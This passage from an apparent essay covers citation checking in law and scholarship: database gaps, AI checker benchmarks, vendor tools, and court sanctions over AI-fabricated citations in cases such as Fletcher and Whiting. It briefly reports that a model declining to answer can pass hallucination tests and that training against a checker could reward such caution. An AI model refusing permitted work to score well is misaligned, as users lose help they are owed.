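Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objected that the court had misapplied merger, a doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection is somewhat persuasive here because West tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, and there are few ways to state a legal rule accurately in one sentence. A group of newer research platforms had also supported ROSS in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). ROSS has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

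The ruling does not affect existence checks and quotation checks, since they need only the opinions. Thomson Reuters (2026) itself stressed in a letter to the court that nobody disputed that opinions were freely available. The ruling does affect support checks, because headnotes linked to passages would be excellent training data for a program that judges whether a case supports a claim. A commercial rival of Westlaw that used them would now run a serious legal risk. A free tool, or one that a court built for its own clerks, might have a better fair use defence.

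### What CourtListener could not find

Liu and colleagues measured how gaps in CourtListener, a free database, affect a checker. Their test set has 132 different citations that are correct but return nothing from CourtListener's lookup. If the test set has its proportional share of the benchmark's citations, these make up at least one in eight of its correct ones. Most of the excerpts come from briefs in federal appeals courts, so the gap could well be wider for a brief that relies on state trial court decisions.

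Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of the 132 (65.9%), apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 flagged 33 (25.0%), verified another 40 through web searches or broader searches of CourtListener, and left 33 unresolved. When a broader CourtListener search succeeded, the database presumably had the opinion but not under the citation the lawyer used. Adding parallel citations to existing records might therefore close part of the gap without adding any opinions.

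Cases missing from the database seem to account for only a small part of the weaker models' false flags, though Liu and colleagues call their share substantial. The precision and recall they report imply about 1,030 false flags in the test for Gemini and about 385 for GPT-5. If each missing citation is counted once, missing cases explain only about 8% or 9% of either model's false flags. A complete database would prevent some false flags, but most would remain.

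A lawyer who relies on an obscure unpublished ruling could easily be falsely accused of fabricating it if the checker's database doesn't include it. There is little risk of this with a famous Supreme Court decision. Newer chatbots also tend to cite less famous cases, which are more likely to be missing.

CourtListener also lacks page markers for some of the opinions it already has, which is one reason the agents missed so many wrong pincites. Adding the missing opinions would not fix this.

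### Paid and free tools for American law

A court or litigant can choose among several tools, which differ most in what they cover and who may use them.

| Tool | What it searches | Who can use it | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw or Lexis | The company's own collection, with a citator | Subscribers | Cost |
| Clearbrief | Collections from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex | Subscribers | Cannot display cases that only Westlaw has |
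| CourtListener | More than 18 million citations | Anyone, including programs | Missing cases and page numbers, and no finished citator |
| PACER | Federal court records | Anyone, with fees for heavy use | No state courts |

CourtListener's 18 million citations correspond to fewer than 18 million decisions, because one decision can have several, as *Mohawk* does.

Clearbrief works inside Microsoft Word and uses databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that the company has mapped Westlaw's citation numbers to these databases, so when a lawyer cites a case by its Westlaw number, the software can often open another company's copy. Clearbrief then checks the quotations and scores how closely the lawyer's sentence matches the source.

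When Westlaw has the only copy, Clearbrief is supposed to identify the citation as verifiable and let the user upload the decision as a PDF. LawNext doesn't explain how the software distinguishes such a case from an invented one with a plausible Westlaw number. The user also has to get the PDF, probably from Westlaw, so the product reduces the need for a second subscription but doesn't remove it.

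The largest gap in the free tools is the lack of a citator. Hicks notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. Free Law Project is building an open one and testing it against a set of good and bad law that it compiled with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until the open citator is ready, people who rely on CourtListener have to do without one.

An open citator will be harder to build than a lookup service, because a person or program has to find the later decisions that mention a case and judge whether each one overrules, narrows or merely distinguishes it. A decision missing from the database can make a real citation look fabricated in an existence check, but in a citator the missing decision may be the one that overturned the case, so the user gets no warning.

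Under the companion *Matthew Bender* ruling, the developer of an open citator may copy bare facts about a case's later history. No court in these copyright disputes decided whether a commercial citator's judgement that a case is weakened has the same protection as a headnote, so a developer would be safer making those judgements from the opinions themselves.

### Canada's free database

Canada's main public database of judgments is CanLII, which the Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains through a non-profit. It is free, covers every Canadian jurisdiction, and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001, according to Liu and colleagues.

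Access to free databases affects what a court can reasonably expect of the people before it. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association*, a 2025 decision, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario observed that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume the same for a litigant without a lawyer, because a search of the free American databases may miss a real case.

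The tribunal's way of numbering its decisions also helps. The remark in that case is at paragraph 37 of 2025 HRTO 2715. HRTO stands for the tribunal, and the paragraph number takes the place of a page number in a publisher's book. Every copy of the decision can therefore carry the same reference, whether on CanLII, a commercial service or the tribunal's own website.

Yet CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, as Liu and colleagues point out in their companion post. A person can look up 20 citations there one by one, but an open-source checker can't do it for them. CourtListener does allow automated access, but it lacks some of the cases that checkers look for. CanLII's rules therefore limit how much automated checking can help a tribunal that receives hundreds of long submissions.

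### Gaps in the scholarly indexes

For academic references, the main indexes are much more open. Programs can query Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar without a research subscription, and these three indexes together describe a large part of the modern journal literature. Lookups can still fail when a server is busy or refuses automated requests.

No single index is close to complete. Most of the good references in HALLMARK were missing from at least one of the three databases that Kim and colleagues searched, although papers from leading machine-learning conferences should be easy to find.

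Coverage is thinner for books, for work in languages other than English, and for grey literature (reports, theses and other material from outside the usual publishing channels). A chapter in an edited book may have no record of its own. If a reference gives a Polish article's title in English and the index has only the Polish title, a comparison of characters would find almost no similarity. Among the references that İlter had to judge by hand, grey literature and works missing from the indexes far outnumbered fabrications. In history or area studies, where authors cite more books and archives, the imbalance would probably be greater.

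Google Scholar covers more of this material. People can search it for free, but it has no official interface for programs, so developers may have to pay for a search service.

An invented citation is easier to disprove in law than in scholarship. A reporter volume has a fixed number of pages, so anyone who owns it can confirm that no case begins on page 443. There is no complete list of books, theses and reports. A scholarly checker can gather evidence that a source is invented, especially when its authors or identifiers belong to another work, but a failed search for an obscure report will never be strong evidence that it doesn't exist.

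### Public databases or paid collections

Liu and colleagues want American courts to provide free access to every case reporter and to official versions of opinions, partly for reasons of fairness. People without lawyers are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have Westlaw, yet they may face sanctions for citations they had no reliable way to check. Liu and colleagues warn that if using AI responsibly comes to require a paid database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky.

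Litigants can partly address the problem by citing only cases they have opened and read. This would prevent nearly all fabricated citations at no cost, but it would limit poorer litigants to the cases in free databases while their opponents could search everything. Reading a case also would not show whether it is still good law.

The vendors defend their position by pointing to the work that goes into their collections. In a supplemental brief, Thomson Reuters (2026) described its headnotes as analysis and synthesis that trained attorney editors had "painstakingly developed". Editors also have to keep up with new decisions, because a citator that nobody updates soon becomes dangerous. Courts that came to depend on Free Law Project, a single non-profit, would have to consider who would maintain its records if its funding failed.

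This is a good argument for paying for headnotes and citators. It is a much weaker argument for paying for the opinions, which public employees write, or their page numbers, which a computer program generated. Sweet feared in 1998 that free copying of page numbers would let competitors take the value of West's system, but Westlaw still attracts subscribers and even start-ups that want to replace it. Public access to the basic record seems compatible with a market for expert analysis of it.

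If courts gave each new decision its own number and numbered its paragraphs, as the Ontario tribunal does, a free checker could verify pincites to those decisions without West's volumes. It would still need West's page breaks for older decisions, which lawyers will be citing for decades.

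## What a clean result does not show

A brief can pass an existence check and a quotation check and still mislead the court. Even a complete database would not prevent this, because both checks only compare a citation with a record. They can't detect that a writer has misread a source or left one out.

### Faults that leave nothing to match

The most obvious error that can remain after a clean result is a paraphrase that cites a real source for a point the source does not make. Even a check of whether the source supports the claim can miss this error. The GPT-5 agent missed about one in six misrepresentations in LePhantomCite.

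*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The answer given is that she thought the states should decide marriage policy. That decision, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is real and any lookup service will find it, but Ginsburg joined the majority.

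Another of the paper's examples relies on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 abortion decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer describes a standard that courts once applied. A support check comparing the answer with the opinion would therefore pass it too, and only a citator would reveal that the decision had been overruled.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a checker starts from the citations in a document and can't flag a case that the writer left out. American ethics rules require lawyers to disclose a directly contrary decision from a controlling court if the other side hasn't mentioned it. Software would have to research the legal question itself to find such a decision, then judge whether it is close enough to matter. A medical review that cites three favourable trials and omits two unfavourable ones presents the same problem.

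### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware corrected a brief by deleting the quotation marks around statements that no court had written, according to the court's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). The case is a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in the Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes.

The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, replied the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

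The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have personal financial interests aligned with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real 2002 decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, but it does not contain that idea.

A quotation check could have caught the original wording. After the correction there was no quotation to check, so the brief would have done better in an automated check while being just as wrong about the law. When the defendants objected, Rollo insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported the arguments. An existence check would have confirmed only that they existed.

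On 1 July, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show why the court should not sanction them. Among other things, Rollo had to explain why the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and say whether he had read the opinions before filing it.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but spared the firm, which had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the tool used for the brief. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. The judge found a lack of care, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

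Will had already seen authorities misused in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), where a self-represented litigant also cited cases that did not support the propositions given. Not every correction goes the way Rollo's did. Langham (2026) describes lawyers who made similar errors in 2025 and then withdrew their mischaracterisations of cases along with the false quotations.

### Harvey's test of AI-written briefs

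Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has tested how well language models write briefs. It built the test from opinions in CourtListener and federal cases in RECAP, Free Law Project's archive of court records. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener for case law.

Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. They also made errors involving decisions that courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

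A citator should catch decisions that courts have set aside. A program could also compare a brief with earlier filings and list the arguments that were dropped. But it would struggle to tell whether dropping an argument was a mistake, because lawyers often give up a weak point to make the rest more credible. Hicks leaves that judgement to a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

The test appears to extend Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks imitate a partner's request to a junior lawyer. Harvey uses that benchmark to evaluate its own products. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), Harvey hopes the benchmark will show when legal agents become useful, as earlier benchmarks did for coding agents. Harvey would gain if law firms accepted its benchmark. Still, a seller of legal AI has little reason to exaggerate how often good models harm a client's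 case. Hicks gives no failure rates, so the test is evidence that these errors occur, but not of how common they are.

### When an index lists an invented reference

An existence check also assumes that the index contains only real works, which isn't true of Google Scholar. Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar collects references from papers and, when it can't match one to a document, creates an entry marked "[CITATION]". If an author publishes an invented reference, Google Scholar may therefore list it. Other authors can find the entry and cite it, and each citation makes it look more established. A later checker that searches Google Scholar by title will find an exact match.

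People can make the same mistake. Information Matters notes that many researchers assume a paper exists if Google Scholar lists it. Some don't check at all. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

False references can also be matched to real papers, and a checker that trusts the match will pass them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dentistry journal had cited one of his publications. Cabanac did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, so it may have been a chimeric reference that Google Scholar had matched to the real paper.

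Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has separate entries for some invented references. Nobody seems to have measured how often a later check accepts one of these references as real. If Google Scholar had created entries for only a tenth of the 146,932 fabricated references that Zhao's group estimated for 2025, there would be nearly 15,000 such entries.

Contamination could also lower the counts in the audits. The *Lancet* group searched Google Scholar among other indexes, so it would have missed an invented reference already listed there unless it excluded citation-only entries.

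The remedy is to check what kind of record a search has found, as CiteAnchor did with the invented survey by "Chen Zhu". A DOI record from a publisher is much better evidence than a "[CITATION]" entry, though a fraudulent journal can register DOIs too. Legal databases are less likely to contain invented cases because they list decisions, not every case that a brief mentions. But an agent that falls back on a web search, as the Princeton agent does, could find an invented case in the brief that introduced it.

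### Whether checking shifts the errors

Once writers know what a checker tests, the errors that remain will mostly be ones it doesn't test. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose a batch of briefs contains 30 invented cases and 20 misdescribed ones. If an existence check removes all the invented cases, misdescribed cases rise from 40% of the errors to 100%, although their number hasn't changed.

Better drafting tools may increase the number as well. Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools, retrieve real papers before a language model writes the answer. Tay sets out how such a tool can prevent invented references:

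1. The software labels each retrieved paper R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes an answer that cites these labels.
3. Ordinary code rejects any label that does not belong to a retrieved paper, and the model tries again.
4. Code, not the model, fills in the full references.

Tay tested 100 references from the two tools. An automated checker matched 93 and flagged seven, but all seven were real works with defective metadata. Since none of the 100 was fabricated, the true fabrication rate is probably below 3%.

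The model might still cite one source for something it read in another, or overstate what the source found. When a claim is doubtful, a chatbot without a search tool might invent a source, whereas one with a search tool may cite the most closely related real paper. That reference passes the existence check, but the claim is no better supported.

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* scores a response that refuses to discuss Supreme Court opinions without a citation. The response passes four of the paper's five tests but does not correct the user's mistake about Ginsburg. Training AI against a checker could reward this kind of caution.

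All of these changes can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Somebody who does want to deceive, such as a paper mill owner, could choose faults that a journal doesn't test for, and the mix of errors would shift in the same direction. A shift is therefore not evidence of evasion. To establish evasion, an investigator would need evidence about what the writer knew and did.

No study seems to have measured whether errors have shifted. The Fifth Circuit remarked that false quotations and statements of law are now common, but did not count them. The two large audits of scientific papers looked for missing sources and did not test whether real ones supported the text. Baethge and Jergas's estimate for medical papers, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT, would be a useful baseline if someone applied the same method to recent papers, ideally comparing journals that run existence checks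 with journals that don't.

### Trusting a check that never happened

State Farm's lawyers relied on a citation check that apparently never took place. In August 2026, they admitted that eight filings in a Los Angeles lawsuit cited seven cases that do not exist. The filings also gave wrong names for real cases and attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them.

Jacquelene Robinson, one of the lawyers, had used Irys, an AI product built for legal work. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, she said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Irys's current documentation describes a case search that uses CourtListener, and a separate function for checking citations. The company markets Irys as an alternative to Westlaw. It is unclear which functions Robinson had or used.

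LAist reports that the homeowner's lawyers found the errors and raised them at a court conference on 7 August. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 31 March, so some of the filings may have gone unchallenged for four months.

A simple existence check should have caught the seven invented cases, but an unchecked document can look just like one that has passed. A checker could show the difference by producing a log of every citation, the database searched and the record found. Robinson would then have noticed that the log was missing.

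A lawyer's assurance is a poor substitute for such a record. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling about a lawyer who claimed to open every case in Westlaw, compare each quotation word for word and run a citator. Given the misrepresentations in the lawyer's filings, the court found that these statements "lack any credibility". Adding more lawyers doesn't necessarily help. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes a case in which five lawyers for one company, Lexos, had to answer for two filings with defective AI-generated citations that nobody had checked.

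These cases can't show whether a genuine "verified" label makes people read less. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It notes that fluent, well-organised answers can look authoritative even when the main legal conclusion is wrong. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement of a label's effect. An experiment could give two groups of lawyers the same brief, mark the citations "verified" for one group, and compare how many misdescribed cases each group finds.

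### Whether checking frees people to read

Software may be useful even if it doesn't find everything, because removing the crudest errors lets clerks, editors and opposing lawyers spend their time on the rest. Liu and colleagues take roughly this view of law clerks, whose role they think may grow as AI-written filings multiply. Their agent found typing errors in old briefs, which suggests that software can take over some tedious work.

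The time saved may be small, however. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and each case takes two minutes to look up and 15 minutes to read well enough to judge the point. Reading all 20 cases takes five hours. Automatic lookups save 40 minutes, which is enough to read fewer than three of them, and some of that time goes to checking false flags.

People with time and a motive to check citations don't always report many errors either. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion by IBSpot.com where the lawyers had misused or misquoted authorities. The court then waited for the opposing lawyers' response, which flagged one quotation that did not exist in the cited opinion. The opposing lawyers may have noticed more errors and thought one was enough, but the one they reported is a kind that software can find.

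A crude error, such as an invented case, also suggests that nobody checked the brief, which gives readers a good reason to open the real cases too. If the author's software removes the invented case before filing, readers lose that warning, but any real cases the brief misdescribes remain. If the court's own check finds the invented case in the original filing instead, the court still has the warning.

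I think the reply is right only where someone has set aside time for the reading. The law firm Langham describes now requires a PDF of the underlying opinion for every quotation or parenthetical. The PDF doesn't prove that anyone read the opinion, but it lets a supervisor turn to the cited page and compare it with the brief.

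## Running checks in a court

A law firm that attaches the cited opinion to every quotation in a brief checks its own work before anyone else sees it. The same checks could run when the brief reaches the court's filing system, when the opponent reads it, or when a law clerk prepares the case. The timing affects who pays and how much harm a wrong flag can do. Judges cite cases too, so their drafts also need checking.

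| When the check runs | Who pays | Who sees a flag first | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a missed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filing | The filer | The filer | A few minutes | The filer risks a sanction |
| At electronic filing | The court | The filer or a clerk, depending on the design | A few minutes, or a missed deadline if the system rejects the brief | The opponent or the judge has to find the error |
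| When the opponent reads the brief | The opponent, who may recover the cost | The opponent, then everyone | A public accusation | The judge has to find the error |
| When a clerk prepares the case | The court | The judge's staff | Staff time, and perhaps a needless order to explain | A ruling may rest on false law |
| On the judge's own draft | The court | The judge's staff | A few minutes | A faulty ruling takes effect, and others may cite it |

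Checking before filing is the cheapest option, and the filer can dismiss a mistaken flag in private. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists several free tools and one with prices starting at $19.99 per document. A lawyer who uploads an unfiled brief has to ask where the company running the tool stores it and who can read it.

Opponents often find the errors that filers miss, and courts have begun to order filers to compensate them. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appellate judge criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about the other side's fictitious cases. But an opponent without a lawyer may lack the time or database access to find fake citations.

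A check at electronic filing would cover every brief, including those that nobody reads closely. It would also produce many false flags, because most citations are good. If the system automatically rejected flagged briefs, people could miss deadlines even though the cases they cited were real. Accepting the brief and warning the filer would be much safer.

### What courts have adopted

In February 2026, South Korea's judiciary added a function to its information portal that lets the public check whether a case number exists, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms*. It has also produced a guidebook for judges that includes prompts for checking cited cases with AI. Nationwide distribution of the guidebook began in March 2026, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*.

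The portal could have exposed a nonexistent Supreme Court precedent that a lawyer cited in Daegu. It would not have helped in Ulsan, where a lawyer used Google Gemini to find a precedent, did not read it properly, and cited it in an unrelated case.

Other parts of the Korean response were still proposals in mid-2026. The judiciary wanted a law allowing fines for false precedents and a rule requiring parties to disclose whether they had used AI. A task force had also suggested that parties whose unverified AI material delays a case could have to pay all the litigation costs, according to Financial News' *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs* (2026).

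In the United States, some judges' staff already use commercial citation checkers. Judge Henry Wingate (2025), of the federal trial court in southern Mississippi, described one in a letter answering a senator's questions, and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey described another. In both chambers, law clerks are supposed to verify the tool's work. BriefCatch, a legal software company, offers its checker, RealityCheck, to its federal and state court clients, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs*. This does not show how many courts run filed briefs through it.

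Courts are also testing AI for tasks other than screening citations. In March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court began piloting a product called Learned Hand with a small group of judicial officers. It sorts records, summarises filings and drafts orders, according to Hoodline's *LA Superior Court Pilots Learned Hand AI For Judges* (2026). A closer precedent for citation screening is a collaboration between Stanford and Los Angeles County, which Liu and colleagues cite, on AI tools that screen default judgments for defects.

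Liu's group proposes a similar screen for citations, at or before filing. The law clerks who now look for invented cases could then spend more time helping people without lawyers. Two other proposals would make the filer do more of the work. *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* (Walter, 2026) proposes requiring filers to submit the cases they cite, so that software could review them on arrival. An article in The National Law Review proposes requiring every citation to link to a reputable database or an official website.

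Hyperlinking citations takes less work than attaching the cases, and a lawyer who has to find a link for an invented case will probably discover that it doesn't exist. Attaching the cases helps more, because the court's software could then check quotations against the full text, even for decisions that a free database lacks. But a litigant who can't afford Westlaw may have no copy to attach, so the court would have to accept copies from any source or retrieve some itself.

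### Certification and disclosure

A court needs fewer resources to make filers promise that they have checked their citations than to check them itself. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. The same year, Canada's Federal Court began requiring a declaration in documents with AI-generated content. Some courts only remind people of their duties. The federal trial court for southern Texas, for example, has a standing order that cautions lawyers and self-represented litigants against using AI without checking its output. In Ukraine, part of the Supreme Court has ruled that citing Supreme Court decisions that do not exist is a bad-faith use of procedural rights, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Submission of procedural documents citing non-existent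 Supreme Court resolutions and legal positions* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule much like Starr's and rejected it. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court published a draft and received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead.

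A rule that depends on AI use is also hard to apply, because a court often can't establish who or what wrote a passage. A general duty to check every citation avoids this problem. Neither kind of rule detects bad citations by itself, and a lawyer can still sign a certificate without having opened the cases.

### What vendors claim for their tools

BriefCatch claims that RealityCheck works in two stages. It first compares each citation's volume, court and case name with legal databases, without using AI. An AI model then judges whether any quoted words appear in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the point it is cited for. RealityCheck marks each citation green, yellow or red for the user.

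The company's evidence includes a case study of the brief in *Fletcher*. Above the Law, a legal news site, described a trial of RealityCheck on a brief from the law firm Gordon Rees, which had already admitted that the brief contained hallucinations. Both briefs were known to be bad, so these demonstrations provide little evidence of how often the tool flags good citations. Above the Law's summary of *Fletcher* mentions citations that led to entirely different cases, an error the court's own list does not include.

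Clearbrief's Cite Check Report flags possible errors in citations to the evidence in a case as well as to past decisions. That could be useful, because a lawyer can misquote testimony as easily as a judicial opinion. Black describes the Cite Check Report, RealityCheck and five other products, but gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, ran a small independent trial of CiteCheck AI, a tool sold by LawDroid, for the legal technology blog LawSites. He uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, and the tool identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. He then added a few fake citations to a real appellate brief. The tool found those too, but it also marked a number of good citations as invalid.

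Some of the good citations had only a Westlaw number, and the tool gave these the same message as the invented cases. Others failed because the case name didn't match CourtListener's closely enough. Ambrogi's brief cited *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, but CourtListener spells out "United States Department of Justice". The tool scored the two names as 71.7% similar, below its threshold of 80%. Lawyers routinely abbreviate party names in citations, so this is likely to happen often.

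Ambrogi preferred a tool that errs on the side of caution, which makes sense for a lawyer checking their own draft. A clerk who received the same report about someone else's brief might wrongly suspect the brief's author. Two documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody independent seems to have published one for CiteCheck AI, RealityCheck or Clearbrief.

### *Fletcher v. Experian*

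*Fletcher* reached the Fifth Circuit as an appeal against sanctions. A Texas trial court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay the other side about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation. The Fifth Circuit set that order aside in January 2026, partly because the lawyer needed a better chance to defend himself. By then the court had found a new problem in the firm's reply brief, which another lawyer, Heather Hersh, had signed.

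The judges counted 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. For example, the brief relied on *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award, when the decision affirmed one. The court did not describe any of the cited cases as non-existent, so a check that only confirms that cases exist would probably have passed the brief. One of the false quotations was attributed to the opponent's brief, so a checker that searches only judicial opinions would not have had the source.

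The court sent Hersh the list and asked how she had verified her statements. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe this and sent further questions. She then named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw and two AI products as her sources. The judges checked the free sites' summaries of the cases and found none of the false quotations.

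Hersh did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly, and she said it had only helped to organise the arguments. The court concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. On 18 February it ordered her to pay $2,500. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

### *Whiting v. City of Athens*

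A month later the Sixth Circuit imposed far heavier sanctions on two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations across three appeals. The judges investigated after the city suggested, in a footnote to its brief, that something was wrong with the citations.

The court ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited and highlight every quotation. They also had to say who had written the briefs, whether AI had helped, and how anyone had checked the citations. They answered none of this, called the order void because the clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment.

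Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they had to pay the city side's legal fees for all three appeals and twice its costs. The court also referred them to its chief judge for possible discipline. Bush's reasons for the severity included the lawyers' defiance, earlier findings that both had been dishonest, and the failure of smaller fines to deter other lawyers.

Bush adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. The court therefore did not need to find that AI had produced the citations, and LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that it never did.

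### *State v. Smith*

In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist. She admitted this and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain where the cases came from. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

*THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the court did not determine where the citations came from. The court struck them and the related arguments, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. A public database of AI failures still listed generative AI as the system involved in the case, contrary to its own published rules. If the court's rule had applied only to AI-drafted text, the court would have had to deal with the lawyer's denial that she had used AI.

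In March the same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, had gone further in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*. It struck a brief with many non-existent or inaccurate citations and quotations, dismissed the appeal, and referred the lawyer for discipline.

Both Nebraska rulings also affected the lawyers' clients. A person appealing a criminal conviction is unlikely to have checked the lawyer's citations and could lose a sound argument because some were invented. The Sixth Circuit was more careful in *Whiting* and did not sanction the client, because it had no evidence that he had taken part in the misconduct. If some real authority also supports an argument, a court can ignore the invented case and consider the rest.

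In November 2026 Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, partly because she had been dishonest about her citations to four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts.

### Errors in judges' own drafts

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Judge Wingate had issued an order in a suit by a Mississippi teachers' union, and Judge Neals an opinion in a securities case involving the company CorMedix. In each case a party pointed out errors in the ruling.

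Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) listed the complaints about the CorMedix opinion in a letter to Neals. The defendants had told the court that the opinion attributed statements to them that they had never made, cited decisions for quotations they did not contain, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Lawyers make the same errors with AI, but the errors are more dangerous in a ruling because later litigants may cite it as law.

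Wingate wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including the cite-checking tool. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help write this order, and an early draft went onto the public docket before any of the reviews. The mistake was in the office procedure, so a more accurate checker would not have prevented it, but a filing system that blocks orders without a completed citation report might have.

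Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff print the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final version. Neals banned the use of AI in drafting opinions and orders and added further review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's method looks more reliable because a missing printout is easier to notice than a breach of a ban. But the printouts cover only case law, so catching an invented statement attributed to a defendant requires checking the documents in the suit.

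Wingate also removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it, but this makes the court's mistake harder for outsiders to examine. A copy survives as an exhibit to a motion in the case.

An AI task force set up by the federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use. The courts declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Publishing it would let lawyers see what checks they can expect courts to run on a ruling.

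### From a flag to a sanction

Before a court acts on a flagged citation, a person should look for the source. The Sixth Circuit's appendix in *Whiting* is a good model. One brief cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty., TN, 2024 WL 2012345". The court tried the Westlaw number, searched its own archive, and looked for other decisions with the same name. It found three trial court rulings in cases called *Berg v. Knox County*, but none concerned the point in the brief.

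Another citation, to "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647, 655", led to unrelated decisions of a different court. The judges found a real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, an unpublished decision from 2023. It supported one statement in the brief but contradicted the claim that self-represented litigants are exempt from a certain kind of sanction. A checker that stopped at the failed lookup would have missed both the support and the contradiction. The court left typing errors and sloppy citations out of its count.

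The court should then tell the filer exactly what seems wrong. The Fifth Circuit's order in *Fletcher* set out each suspect quotation beside its source, which gave Hersh something specific to answer. A general warning that a brief "appears to contain AI hallucinations" would leave an honest lawyer guessing which passages the court doubts, especially if the problem is a gap in the court's database.

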